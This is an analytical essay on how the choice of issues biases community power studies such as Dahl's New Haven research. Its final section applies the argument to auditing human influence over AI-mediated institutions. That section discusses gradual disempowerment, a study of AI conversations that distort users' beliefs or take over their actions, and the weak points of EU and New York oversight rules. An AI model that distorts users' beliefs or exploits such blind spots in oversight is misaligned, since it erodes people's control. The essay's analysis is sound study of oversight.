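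The mayor's formal powers alone make the change hard to explain. Lee governed under a city charter that he later tried and failed to replace, and Celentano had held the same office. *Who Governs?* also says that an executive-centered coalition could dissolve if its leaders can no longer reconcile their aims. Dahl was therefore describing what one mayor had achieved for a time, not a permanent feature of the arenas.

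In redevelopment, however, other conditions changed along with the mayor. Domhoff points out that no federally funded project anywhere got beyond the planning stage until Congress revised the program in 1954. New Haven also had to wait for a state court to rule on whether redevelopment was constitutional, and for the state to agree to pay for the Oak Street Connector. A mediocre mayor who took office in 1954 might therefore have looked more effective than a capable one who took office in 1949. The new law alone is unlikely to explain the size of New Haven's later grants, because Newark and Boston had the same law. But the mayor and federal policy changed at almost the same time, so New Haven's case alone cannot show how much was due to each.

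The comparison is weaker still for the schools, where Dahl covered only one year before Lee, and most useful for nominations.

Dahl also treated the parties as separate from the mayor's coalition. He classed their relations as "rival sovereignties fighting it out", because one party's gain in an election is the other's loss and they have no agreement to divide the territory. During the research, he and his colleagues had recognized that nominations and elections might follow a different pattern from education and redevelopment. This is good evidence that he did not choose three arenas and then declare that the mayor dominated them all. But it concerns relations between the parties, and Lee could have dominated the Democrats while fighting the Republicans. In a passage that Stone quotes, Wolfinger lists "Lee's control of his government and party" among the advantages that kept the Church Street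 project alive, along with technical skill, talent for public relations, and an alliance with businessmen and Yale.

### The defeat over the city charter

In 1958, only a year after his record reelection, Lee tried to get a new city charter and failed. His popularity as a candidate therefore did not get him everything he wanted. Stone and Whelan, who take the episode from Dahl's own account, describe the new charter as a way for Lee to extend his influence over policy. They argue that the old and new forms of government continued side by side, with the mayor strong in redevelopment but much weaker in many other matters.

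The defeat gives the pluralists some support. Dahl would hardly have reported a serious failure by the man he identified as the city's leading politician if he had wanted only to document the mayor's success. The defeat also fits his view that the mayor had to bargain for what he got.

But the critics' best single example is charter revision, which was outside the three arenas Dahl compared: redevelopment, schools and nominations. Lee had tried to increase his own authority through a new charter and lost. If charter revision had been one of the three, the mayor would have looked less dominant. One defeat cannot show how he would have done in policing or public health, particularly since a new charter might threaten officials who had no reason to oppose a new highway. It does show that his success in the chosen arenas did not extend automatically to other important questions.

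Stone and Whelan's explanation of Lee's strength in redevelopment suggests that he might have been weaker in other arenas. He could leave the aldermen out because outside grants paid for most of the work. In an arena that depended on local taxes and ordinary legislation, he would have needed their votes. The Democrats' large majority might have supplied those votes, but Lee would have had to hold it together, a harder test of his leadership than running an agency that answered to him.

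### Telling a finding from an effect of the choice

The mayor's dominance is a finding, rather than a product of the study's design, if its methods could have identified someone else as the leader. Choosing to study nominations did not rule that out. The school results come much closer to being settled in advance, since the board's successes could count in Lee's favor simply because he had appointed its members, even if he had not prevailed over anyone.

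Redevelopment is the difficult case, and Domhoff's two criticisms of it are hard to reconcile. He says that the mayor controlled the program when Dahl studied it, which makes the choice look biased. He also says that the bank and Yale "ruled" while Lee and Logue merely "governed". If the bank and Yale did have more power over redevelopment, Dahl did not choose an arena that the mayor dominated, and a better study of the same arena would have shown this. The two criticisms are compatible only if the mayor appeared to dominate redevelopment but did not. In that case, Dahl's main mistake was how he assigned credit, and he would have repeated it in any arenas he added.

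Evidence from the time could separate these possibilities better than more interviews. Domhoff reports that Lee's and Logue's papers, which became available at Yale in the 1990s, contain many letters between New Haven, Bush and the federal housing agency. A researcher could use them to find matters on which Lee first disagreed with the bank, Yale or his own appointees, and then check whose position the final plan followed. If the others usually gave way, Lee's leadership was real, at least in redevelopment, but if he usually gave way, it was partly an effect of where the researchers observed him from.

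A comparison with later mayors would help test the rest of the charge. Lee's successors inherited many of the institutions he had built, but not his skills or alliances. If they also led redevelopment and the schools, the mayor's formal position probably explains much of what Dahl found. If the arenas returned to separate leaders after 1969, the pattern depended more on Lee himself.

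## What other choices of issues have found

The defeat of Lee's charter showed that a decision outside the three arenas could turn out quite differently from those inside them. New Haven's government also policed the city, assessed property, set taxes, and dealt with housing and Yale's need for land. Dahl's team did not reconstruct decisions in these fields, so the evidence about them comes from critics, historians and later events. This evidence can suggest what a study of other issues might have found, but it cannot settle the question. Researchers in other places chose different issues, and their results show more directly how much the choice can matter.

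### New Haven matters outside the three arenas

The most serious omission is race and housing. *Power in New Haven* says that Dahl almost totally ignored Black residents in *Who Governs?*. He mentioned them only in passing, as one of the groups that, like the Notables, sometimes got their way and sometimes did not. C. T. Burtenshaw, a critic quoted in the article, replied in 1968 that no decision-maker from 1950 to 1957 appeared to be Black. By 1960, about one in seven residents was Black. Black voters may have had some indirect influence over politicians who wanted their support, but if Burtenshaw was right, they had no direct influence on those decisions by Dahl's own measure.

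Studying race and housing would probably have hurt the pluralist claim that politics is open to every group much more than the claim that no elite rules. *Community Power Studies* describes classic pluralism as holding that politics is basically open and that no group is left in a marginal position. The disputes of the early 1960s over integrating schools and housing estates would have been a hard test of that. But the defeat of integration would not have shown that a ruling elite existed, because white residents of quite ordinary means could have defeated it without any help from the banks.

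Dahl's measure of power was a problem as well as his choice of arenas. His study covered redevelopment, which moved many poor and Black families out of their homes. Domhoff writes that the Black families ended up in public housing and other segregated districts. He also argues that downtown interests wanted the Oak Street Connector partly as a barrier against poor neighborhoods such as the Hill, and that state highway officials had opposed the road as unnecessary. The Connector was on Dahl's list of decisions, so he could have asked who lost a home to it and whether anyone had tried to stop it. But his measure credited people for successful proposals and vetoes, so it left out tenants who had made neither.

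Douglas Rae, a Yale political scientist who published a history of the city in 2003, deplored what redevelopment did to these families. But according to Domhoff, he thought Dahl had correctly analyzed how the program came about. The two judgments are compatible, since a scholar can be right about who made a decision and write very little about the people it harmed.

*Power in New Haven* treats the city's riots as a sign that Black residents felt left out, and says that pluralist models do not usually include riots. The article dates them to the summer of 1968, but the worst disturbances came in August 1967. Many American cities with very different governments had riots in those years, so the New Haven riots are weak evidence about anything peculiar to the city's leadership. But they do count against Dahl's view that a group could fairly easily join the small circle of politically active citizens,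 and that politicians would respond to what people wanted if they thought it would win votes.

Policing is harder to judge. In 1977 the *New Haven Journal-Courier* revealed that the city's police had run illegal wiretaps from 1964 to 1971, mostly under Lee. The wiretaps came after Dahl's fieldwork, but they suggest that adding a fourth arena does not help much if the important decisions in it are secret. A researcher using the decisional method would have studied police budgets, appointments and promotions, where there were documents and people willing to talk, and would have been unlikely to hear about the wiretaps.

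A later episode in policing supports Dahl's choice to study party nominations, which Domhoff had dismissed as a mere procedure for filling offices. Early in 2012, neighborhood candidates backed by a national union, UNITE HERE, became the dominant force on New Haven's Board of Aldermen. Domhoff reports that within a week the police chief had resigned and the city had restored neighborhood policing. The episode happened half a century after Dahl's research, and the resignation may have had several causes, but a change in policing did quickly follow a change in who held office, which is the kind of case Domhoff had asked for.

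Property assessments might have made a better test of elite rule than any of the three arenas. If the assessor had lowered the valuations of the fifty largest owners, who held nearly a third of the total, by a tenth, and the city had still needed the same revenue, everyone else's tax bill would have risen by about 3 percent. The owners would have gained a great deal and each of the other taxpayers would have lost a little, so opponents would have been unlikely to organize. The interests of the Economic Notables and other taxpayers would also have plainly conflicted, as Dahl's 1958 test required, whereas their interests in reviving downtown mostly did not. This is a reason to think somebody should have checked whether large owners got favorable assessments, though it is not evidence that they did.

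A study of Yale's growth would have reached different conclusions about the university's power depending on the decade it covered. According to Domhoff, Yale's expansion in the two decades before the Second World War made much valuable downtown property exempt from tax, and the university refused to pay the city anything in return. A researcher who studied that period would have found a university that did as it liked. In 1973, Yale wanted to build two new residential colleges, but the city's legislators vetoed them because the city would lose tax revenue, as Bowie (2009) recounts in *Poison Ivy* from the papers of Yale's president. That outcome is closer to Dahl's picture of an institution in a weak political position.

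The 1973 defeat did not affect Yale's tax exemption. Yale began making voluntary payments toward the city's fire services only in the 1990s. In 2004 it paid $4.18 million, less than 0.03 percent of its endowment of about $15 billion. A count of disputes would include the veto as a loss for Yale but leave out all the years in which the exemption continued.

### Studies that selected issues in other ways

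No city keeps a list of its issues that a researcher could sample. The sociologists Michael Aiken and Paul Mott, whom Rice quotes, asked which issues are most essential to a community, what period they should be taken from, and how to sample them. Researchers have answered these questions very differently.

In Syracuse, New York, a team led by the sociologist Linton Freeman examined 39 issues and published the results in *Metropolitan decision-making* and *Patterns of local community leadership* (1968). The team began with a much longer list and kept the issues that had been decided, that had involved a choice between alternatives, and that informants from different parts of the community thought important. Dahl listed about 25 decisions in his three arenas, so the Syracuse study covered somewhat more issues, on a wider range of subjects.

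Freeman's team found that the most active participants in these decisions were largely not the people whom informants named as leaders. The reputed leaders mostly headed the city's biggest organizations. Government officials, professional staff and employees of large companies, whom the team called "Effectors", did much of the work on particular decisions. Pluralists could take this as proof that reputation is a bad guide to power, but Hunter's defenders could answer that employees generally do what their employers want. The wider selection of issues did not settle that argument, because the two sides disagreed about how to assign credit within each decision. The same difficulty arose in New Haven over the bank's part in the Church Street project.

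Schumaker took the 29 issues for his study of Lawrence, Kansas, from the years 1977 to 1987. He thought there was "no universe of issues" from which to draw at random, so he used issues already covered by public opinion surveys of residents. When he chose the questions for those surveys, he had tried to vary the governing body, the amount of controversy and the principles at stake. He admitted that the set probably had too many controversial issues. It also had more issues about growth, land use and public services than about welfare, taxes and personal liberty.

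He interviewed 36 officials and 203 other people, and chose 35 notables by their reputation for wealth or social standing. For each issue, he then compared the outcome with what most members of each group had wanted. Outcomes matched the wishes of elected representatives 88 percent of the time and those of notables 72 percent of the time. They also matched the wishes of citizens, as measured by surveys and referendums, 72 percent of the time. These percentages leave out a few issues that had no clear winner or on which the group was evenly split.

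Schumaker's results for each issue show what a narrower study of Lawrence would have found. The table groups the results by chapter subject.

| Field | Outcomes that matched notables' wishes | Outcomes that matched representatives' wishes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Form of government and leadership | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Economic development | 4 of 5 | 5 of 6 |
| Neighborhood protection | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
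| Limits on individual choices | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Services, welfare and taxes | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Downtown | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| All fields | 18 of 25 | 22 of 25 |

The downtown issues, four proposed shopping malls and a parking lot, were the closest thing in Lawrence to New Haven's redevelopment arena. A researcher who studied only those would have reported that the notables usually lost, while one who studied only the form of government would have reported that they always won. The conclusion about notables therefore depends a good deal on which issue area is studied. The choice hardly affects the conclusion that elected representatives usually got what they wanted, because they did well in every area.

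The numbers in each row are small, so the poor record downtown could be due to chance. If the notables' seven losses had fallen at random among the 25 issues, any given five issues would include at least three of the losses about 11 percent of the time. But a researcher who studied only five issues could not tell whether they were typical.

Schumaker found no case in which the notables prevailed against most of the officials who made the decision. When he adjusted statistically for what the other groups wanted, only the representatives had a clear independent effect on outcomes. This looks like strong support for Dahl, who also gave elected officials a central role.

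Schumaker, however, interviewed the officials in 1984, when all but one of the issues were over, and recorded their final judgments. Some said that these differed from their first positions and from how they had voted. If officials tended to come to support outcomes they had at first accepted under pressure, the figure of 88 percent is too high. Asking them before the votes would have been better, though difficult for 29 issues spread over ten years.

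The Lawrence study also bears on Hunter's method. Schumaker contacted the 100 people with the highest reputations for influence in the city, and only 45 percent said they had been directly involved in any of the 29 issues, even though the selection was wide. The others may have had influence without direct involvement, or the surveys may have omitted the issues that concerned them, but it is at least as likely that many of them had less power than people supposed.

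Schumaker later let politicians choose the issues. For *Group Involvements in City Politics and Pluralist Theory*, Schumaker (2013) interviewed 75 mayors and council members in eight cities in and around Kansas City and asked them to name the most controversial or significant recent issues. He selected the 73 issues, eight to ten per city, that they mentioned most often and that had reached at least some council votes. The officials could not name any group that had been active or influential on 18 of these issues. When he asked what had affected their votes, they called group pressure irrelevant 69 percent of the time.

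Picking controversial issues should have made organized groups look busier than they normally are, so finding so little group activity is more impressive than it would be in a random sample of issues. The evidence about influence is weaker because it comes from politicians explaining their own votes. They said economic considerations and their own ethical principles mattered most, but few politicians like to say they gave in to pressure.

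Matthew Crenson, in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), looked for places where an issue had not been raised. He compared two neighboring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated employment, did so only in 1962. Crenson found little sign that U.S. Steel had fought the proposal. He thought the company's reputation for power had been enough to keep people from raising the matter for years. He then used interviews with local leaders in about fifty American cities and found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where those leaders thought industry was powerful, even after he allowed for how polluted the air was.

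This is the best evidence from the period that a study of public disputes can miss something important. A researcher who reconstructed Gary's decisions in the 1950s would have found none on pollution, and so no victories or defeats for U.S. Steel to count. But Crenson measured industry's power partly by reputation, which pluralists would not accept. Residents of Gary may also have put up with smoke because they valued the jobs. His comparison does not fully separate this explanation from fear of the company, since either could have kept people silent.

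Crenson also observed that where economic development was a prominent local concern, leaders tended to pay less attention to dirty air. If that was generally true, a researcher who selects a city's most prominent program will be studying the one that draws attention away from other matters. New Haven had more redevelopment for its size than any other city, so its officials may have had unusually little time for other matters, and a study of redevelopment cannot show what those were.

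All of these researchers used judgment at some point to choose their issues. Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three colleagues came much closer to a random sample in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), a study of national politics. Federal law requires lobbyists to file reports. They drew lobbyists at random from those reports, giving the more active ones a better chance of selection, and asked each about the most recent issue he or she had worked on. This gave them 98 issues. They interviewed more than 300 people about these issues and followed each issue for up to four years.

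On about six issues in ten, policy had not changed by the end. The side with more money had only a slight advantage on average, and people who defended existing policy usually won. A researcher who had picked famous battles would probably have missed this, because battles become famous when something seems about to change. Famous battles are also unusual. In an earlier article on 137 issues drawn from the same kind of reports, Baumgartner and Beth Leech found that the most heavily lobbied 5 percent attracted more than 45 percent of the lobbying, while the least lobbied half attracted less than 3 percent.

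The results do not show that wealth is unimportant in Washington. Existing policy reflects earlier struggles, so a rich interest that won long ago now needs only to prevent change, and its success will be hard to distinguish from inertia. The sampling frame also contains only issues that somebody was paid to work on, so it would have left out Gary's smoke in the early 1950s.

### Whether the method predicts the answer

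In 1966, the sociologist John Walton asked whether researchers' methods accounted for their conclusions. His review covered 33 studies of 55 communities, according to Given and Mitchell's study of local influence in two small Ohio communities. Rice quotes Walton's conclusion that an investigator's discipline tends to determine his method, which in turn tends to determine the power structure he reports. Sociologists tended to ask about reputations and find an elite, while political scientists tended to trace decisions and find several competing groups.

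This pattern is disturbing, but it does not prove that the methods caused the disagreement. Researchers using different methods may have chosen different kinds of city. *Community structure and leadership structure*, which repeated two earlier statistical studies with data on 39 communities, confirmed that communities with larger populations tended to have less centralized leadership. If the pluralists tended to study larger places, they would have found more pluralism whatever their method. But the same study concluded that population and similar characteristics were not good predictors of leadership, so differences between cities probably leave a good deal of the disagreement unexplained.

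Using both methods in one place is more informative. Blankenship did this in two communities in New York State and found considerable overlap between the reputed leaders and the people active in decisions. Domhoff goes further and maintains that the methods usually give about the same picture. Syracuse is an exception, at least for individuals.

Scholars disagree about what the second study of Atlanta found, although Atlanta should be the clearest case. Rice reports that Kent Jennings found pluralism in the city where Hunter had found an elite. Domhoff cites the same work among the studies that proved Hunter right. Robert Presthus, who had used both methods himself, offered a likely explanation. He thought that sociologists and political scientists had to some extent both seen rule by a few, and that political scientists had given it a more flattering name. Some of Walton's pattern may therefore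 reflect the labels researchers chose rather than what they observed.

Walton's comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the choice of issues, because a researcher who switches from studying reputations to studying decisions changes his informants, his definition of power and his subject matter together. The Lawrence results are more useful here because the method stayed the same and only the field varied.

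### The arithmetic of a small selection

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula in 2018 for the error that results when a sample is not random. He was concerned with opinion polls and large data sets, but the formula works equally well for arenas:

error = *r* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *s*.

The error is a group's average influence in the arenas studied minus its average in all of them. *N* is the number of arenas that exist, *n* is the number studied, and *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of the group's influence across all the arenas. *r* is the correlation between how influential the group is in an arena and whether the researcher studied that arena. It is positive if he tended to pick arenas where the group was strong, and negative if he tended to pick ones where it was weak.

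In an invented city, the mayor leads 4 of 12 arenas. A researcher studies 3 arenas, all of which the mayor happens to lead, and reports that the mayor leads in 100 percent of arenas, when the true figure is 33 percent. Here *s* is 0.47, the square root is 1.73 and *r* is 0.82, and their product is the error of 67 percentage points.

Of the 220 possible selections of 3 arenas from 12, only 4 consist entirely of arenas that the mayor leads, so a random draw would produce such a selection less than 2 percent of the time. A researcher who picks the arenas that everyone is talking about could easily produce one if people are talking about those arenas because of the mayor.

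If arenas are drawn at random, *r* is zero on average, but in any one draw it will be somewhat above or below zero. With 12 arenas, it is typically about 0.30 away from zero, so a researcher who studies 3 of them will typically be off by 25 percentage points. Random selection would therefore have protected Dahl from systematic bias, but three arenas would still have been too few for a good estimate of anyone's overall influence.

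The correlation does not need to be large to cause a large error. If the 25 clear results for notables in Lawrence count as the whole city, a study of the five downtown issues alone would have been wrong by 32 percentage points, even though *r* is only −0.36. Studying more arenas does not help much either. If a researcher studies 10 arenas out of 100 and *r* is 0.3, the error will be about as large as the typical error from drawing a single arena at random.

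Given and Mitchell's study in Ohio is a small, real example of how such a correlation arises. They wanted to test whether people with a reputation for influence actually exerted it in four parts of community life, one of which was civic organizations. They listed six of these organizations, then left out two because no reputed influentials belonged to them and a third because the reputed influentials were all too old to join. They had nobody to ask about in those clubs, but leaving them out removed the organizations where the reputed influentials were least likely to have influence.

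A small selection can also miss an elite altogether. If an elite controls 30 percent of a long list of arenas, the probability that three random ones include none of its arenas is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343,

or about 34 percent. A researcher would need nine random arenas to bring this below 5 percent. An elite confined to 30 percent of arenas would not be a ruling elite in Dahl's sense, so missing it would not make his main conclusion false. It would make the description of the city badly incomplete, especially if the 30 percent included taxes and land.

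A researcher cannot work out *r* from the arenas he has studied, because it depends on the ones he has not. He can roughly estimate it by listing the others and studying a few drawn at random. In the invented city, he could keep his three important arenas and add three drawn at random from the other nine, of which the mayor leads one. Using the random three to represent all nine, he would estimate that the mayor leads in 25 percent of the city's arenas if the draw missed the mayor's remaining arena, or 50 percent if the draw included it. Neither estimate is very close to the true 33 percent, but both are much closer than the 100 percent he would get from the three important arenas alone.

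## Choosing what to examine when auditing human influence over institutions that use AI

An outsider studying an organization that makes more kinds of decision than they can examine has to choose which ones to study. This applies to auditors of AI-mediated institutions, in which AI systems make, rank, draft or filter a substantial share of the decisions. An auditor who wants to know how far people still steer such an institution will overestimate their influence if they have kept more of it over the decisions examined than over the rest. The parallel with New Haven is an inference from how both kinds of study work, rather than a finding from research on AI.

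### The concern and the proposed measures

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. In their account, all three serve people tolerably well for two reasons: people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and all three depend on human labor and thought. A government funded by taxes, for example, has to care whether its citizens can work, and one with human soldiers has to consider that they might refuse orders.

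If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken, and organizations that keep people in charge may lose out to competitors that don't. Formal procedures could still survive. For example, politicians might keep passing laws while relying on AI systems to draft them and to advise on existing law.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a fair objection to a forecast, but it matters less for an audit, which measures only how much influence people have at the time.

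Kulveit and colleagues proposed measures for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they suggested tracking AI's share of national output, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. For culture, they suggested the share of widely consumed content that people created, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI systems are. Their political measures include the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can understand it, and how much ordinary democratic procedures still affect outcomes.

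"Gradual Disempowerment" examines the economy, culture and the state because "this set seems sufficient" to establish how severe the danger could be, and it grants that similar arguments would apply to research or law. This is a good reason when the aim is to show that a danger exists, since losing control of the economy alone might be disastrous, but a weaker one when the aim is to estimate how much influence people have overall. The pluralists had a similar problem when they moved from refuting elite rule to describing New Haven as a whole.

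Some of the measures require a further choice of cases. A researcher who counts major corporate decisions has to decide which ones are major, which is the same threshold problem Polsby had, and also who made them. Suppose an AI system reviews 200 possible factory sites and recommends five, and the company's board picks one. The minutes will show a human decision, although the system ruled out 195 sites.

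Counting decisions also reveals little about whether societal systems still need people in order to run, which is the second reason those systems serve people. An agency might choose its staff's judgment over its software's output in most cases where the two differ, even after it has stopped needing most of those staff. Dahl had similar difficulty measuring the indirect influence of voters.

Proposals from 2026 still lack detail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human agency on a scale from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong and effective influence. It acknowledges that deciding which forms of influence matter requires a normative judgment, but it does not specify how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. A society could therefore score 0.6 whether everyone had moderate influence or a few officials had nearly all of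 it.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework, even within military AI, and suggests that repeated measurements over time might detect it early. These measurements are comparable only if researchers examine the same arenas each time. But if AI moves into a kind of work they did not originally include, the measurements could stay flat while people lose influence there.

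### Anthropic's sample of conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured something narrower across 1.5 million consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, on Claude.ai, the chat service of the AI company Anthropic. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They looked for conversations that could disempower the user by distorting his beliefs about reality, replacing his moral judgments with the AI's, or taking over actions that ought to express his values. One Claude model screened out conversations with negligible relevance, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time. The screening kept almost 90 percent of the conversations that should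 have gone through, so the reported rates are probably a little low.

Severe potential for distorting beliefs, the most common of the severe problems, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculated that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. They found signs of actual distortion less often, in 0.048 percent of conversations for beliefs and 0.018 percent for actions. They regarded these figures as lower bounds because people who regret taking an AI's advice may never return to say so.

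The rates depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations. The researchers sampled conversations at random, so they avoided overstating the overall rate by studying only relationships or understating it by studying only software.

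But random sampling cannot correct for what the sampling frame leaves out. Anthropic's frame contained only consumer conversations, and privacy restrictions limited the researchers to one transcript at a time. The study therefore shows how individual users may lose control of their beliefs and choices, but it was not designed to show whether a ministry or a bank that uses AI has lost control of its policies. Access shaped what the researchers could see, as it had in New Haven, where Wolfinger spent a year at City Hall.

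The rating scale probably explains part of the low rate in software. Its summary for delegated actions includes conversations in which the AI helps only with "low-stakes or technical tasks" in the "none" level. A programmer who lets Claude decide how an agency's software ranks benefit claims may be giving away influence over thousands of other people, yet the conversation could look purely technical. Random sampling also gives that conversation the same weight as a request to fix a typo, much as Dahl's lists mixed large and small decisions.

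To study changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used a different set of conversations, which users had submitted feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise, especially after May 2025. But users chose which conversations to rate, and the researchers noted that a change in who gave feedback might explain the trend. The December figures are much better evidence of how common the problem was than the feedback data are of whether it was growing.

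### The European list of high-risk uses

Lawmakers also have to choose arenas when they decide which uses of AI to regulate. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. These are safety components, regulated products, and systems with listed uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

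Only specified uses within each area count. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, for example, includes systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes systems that score people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU chose these uses because they judged them to pose a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). That is a sensible basis for regulation, but they did not design the list as a sample of the decisions that shape society. It has no entry for drafting legislation, setting public budgets, deciding where companies invest, or choosing what news people see, so it leaves out much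 of what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

The Act also requires human oversight, but only for high-risk systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An official may have these powers to intervene without ever using them, so Dahl's warning against mistaking the means of control for control itself applies here.

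As of December 2026, the oversight duty is law but does not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028.

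Companies that supply AI systems also have some say in which systems count as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Suppliers can claim this exemption for systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a later assessment, such as by indexing and searching files. Systems that profile individuals are never exempt.

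The supplier makes this judgment itself, but it must document its reasons and register the system. Authorities can ask to see the documents. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, keeps the registration requirement but reduces the information that suppliers must provide. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in the Act.

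An auditor who used the list to measure human influence could find it weaker or stronger than it is elsewhere. The exemption removes systems that have little effect on decisions, so AI should matter most in those that remain. But once the oversight duty applies, these will also be the systems where the law requires people to be able to intervene. The auditor would have to examine some unlisted uses to tell whether the list understates or overstates human influence.

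The rules for adding uses create a similar difficulty. The criteria in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* include how widely a system is used, whether it can harm many people, how dependent they are on its output, and how easily the result can be reversed. Several of these seem to resemble Polsby's importance criteria, though that does not show that the drafters borrowed from him. Another criterion is whether a person can override the system. It is reasonable to regulate systems that nobody can override, but an auditor who chose arenas this way would be selecting them partly by the human influence he wanted to measure.

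The Commission can add a use only within the eight existing areas, and only if it is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission does not have to review the areas until August 2028.

### Employers' own judgment in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 covers a single arena, employment. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit each year, publish information about it, and notify candidates. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) quotes the law's definition, which covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In practice, employers must first decide whether their own tools do this, and those that believe their managers still use their own discretion will conclude that they have nothing to audit.

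*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count by Groves and colleagues of only nineteen audits published in the law's first six months. An outsider cannot easily tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has no such tool, has one that it considers outside the law, or is breaking the law. Job applicants can offer little help, because they often do not know that a tool has screened them, according to a newsletter from the state comptroller that the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted.

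The comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and found it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city's agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI. It has since agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes.

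A study of human influence based on the published audits would mainly cover employers who had accepted that their tools mattered. It would miss those who claimed that people were fully in charge, whose claims most need checking. Bachrach and Baratz made a similar complaint about lists of public issues in cities. The New York employers need not be acting in bad faith, since a manager may honestly overestimate how independent he is of a ranking.

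The published audits would be of limited use for examining human influence because they compare how a tool treats different groups of candidates. A tool could treat all groups alike while managers followed it without question. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law leaves open whether an audit covers only the tool or the whole decision process around it. Only an audit of the whole process could show how often managers reject a recommendation.

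### An invented benefits agency

A benefits agency might make eight kinds of decision with the help of AI. An official must formally sign off on three of them: approving or refusing a claim, stopping a payment, and settling an appeal. The other five don't require formal sign-off: ranking claims by urgency, choosing cases for fraud checks, drafting summaries of claimants' files, deciding which documents to request, and assigning cases to staff.

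The auditor asks officials to record what they would do before they see the AI system's output. He then looks only at cases where the two differ, in keeping with Dahl's requirement of disagreement, and counts how often the official's choice stands. People prevail 90 percent of the time in each of the three arenas with a sign-off, and 40 percent of the time in each of the other five. The average across the agency is

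(3 × 90 + 5 × 40) / 8 = 58.75 percent.

An audit of only the three arenas with a sign-off would report 90 percent, which is 31.25 points too high. This mistake would be easy to make because these arenas have named officials to interview, good records, and decisions that everyone agrees matter. But the sign-off that makes them convenient to study also helps people prevail in them, so the correlation in the selection-bias formula is as high as it can be.

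An auditor who distrusts the agency could make the opposite mistake. If he examined only urgency rankings, fraud checks and file summaries because similar systems had caused scandals elsewhere, he would report 40 percent, which is 18.75 percentage points too low. Collections of AI incidents can encourage this choice. For its first review of the high-risk list, the European Commission examined 3,791 reported incidents, mostly from media coverage. Such reports help identify harms, but they are unlikely to include the many cases in which an official quietly corrected an error.

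The 58.75 percent total gives each kind of decision the same weight, but other weightings are also defensible. If the three arenas with a sign-off account for a tenth of the agency's decisions, people prevail in 45 percent of disagreements, assuming that disagreements are equally common in every arena. If those arenas account for four-fifths of the money at stake, the average weighted by money is 80 percent. An auditor should therefore publish the rate for each arena alongside any total.

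Even an accurate measure of how often officials prevail in one kind of decision can miss how another kind limits them. Suppose 1,000 people ask for urgent help and officials have time to read only 600 files, which the AI system selects. Officials may prevail in 90 percent of their disagreements with the system about those 600 claims and have no say over the other 400. New Haven's Board of Finance could similarly limit school spending.

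The 40 percent figure also does not show that the AI system has gained the remaining 60 percent of the influence. A manager may have written the rule for ranking claims, so when the ranking overrides a caseworker, the influence may be the manager's. The auditor would have to find out who set the rule, whether that person understood its effects, and whether anyone could change it. None of these figures measures the influence of claimants, who might have little say regardless of whether officials or software prevailed.

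### Better ways to choose

An auditor could list every kind of decision the agency makes before choosing which to study. This would at least reveal the five arenas that have no sign-off. But it takes a lot of work, and the agency's own records may leave out informal uses, such as a caseworker who pastes a file into a chatbot. Staff may also not think of ranking or summarizing as decisions.

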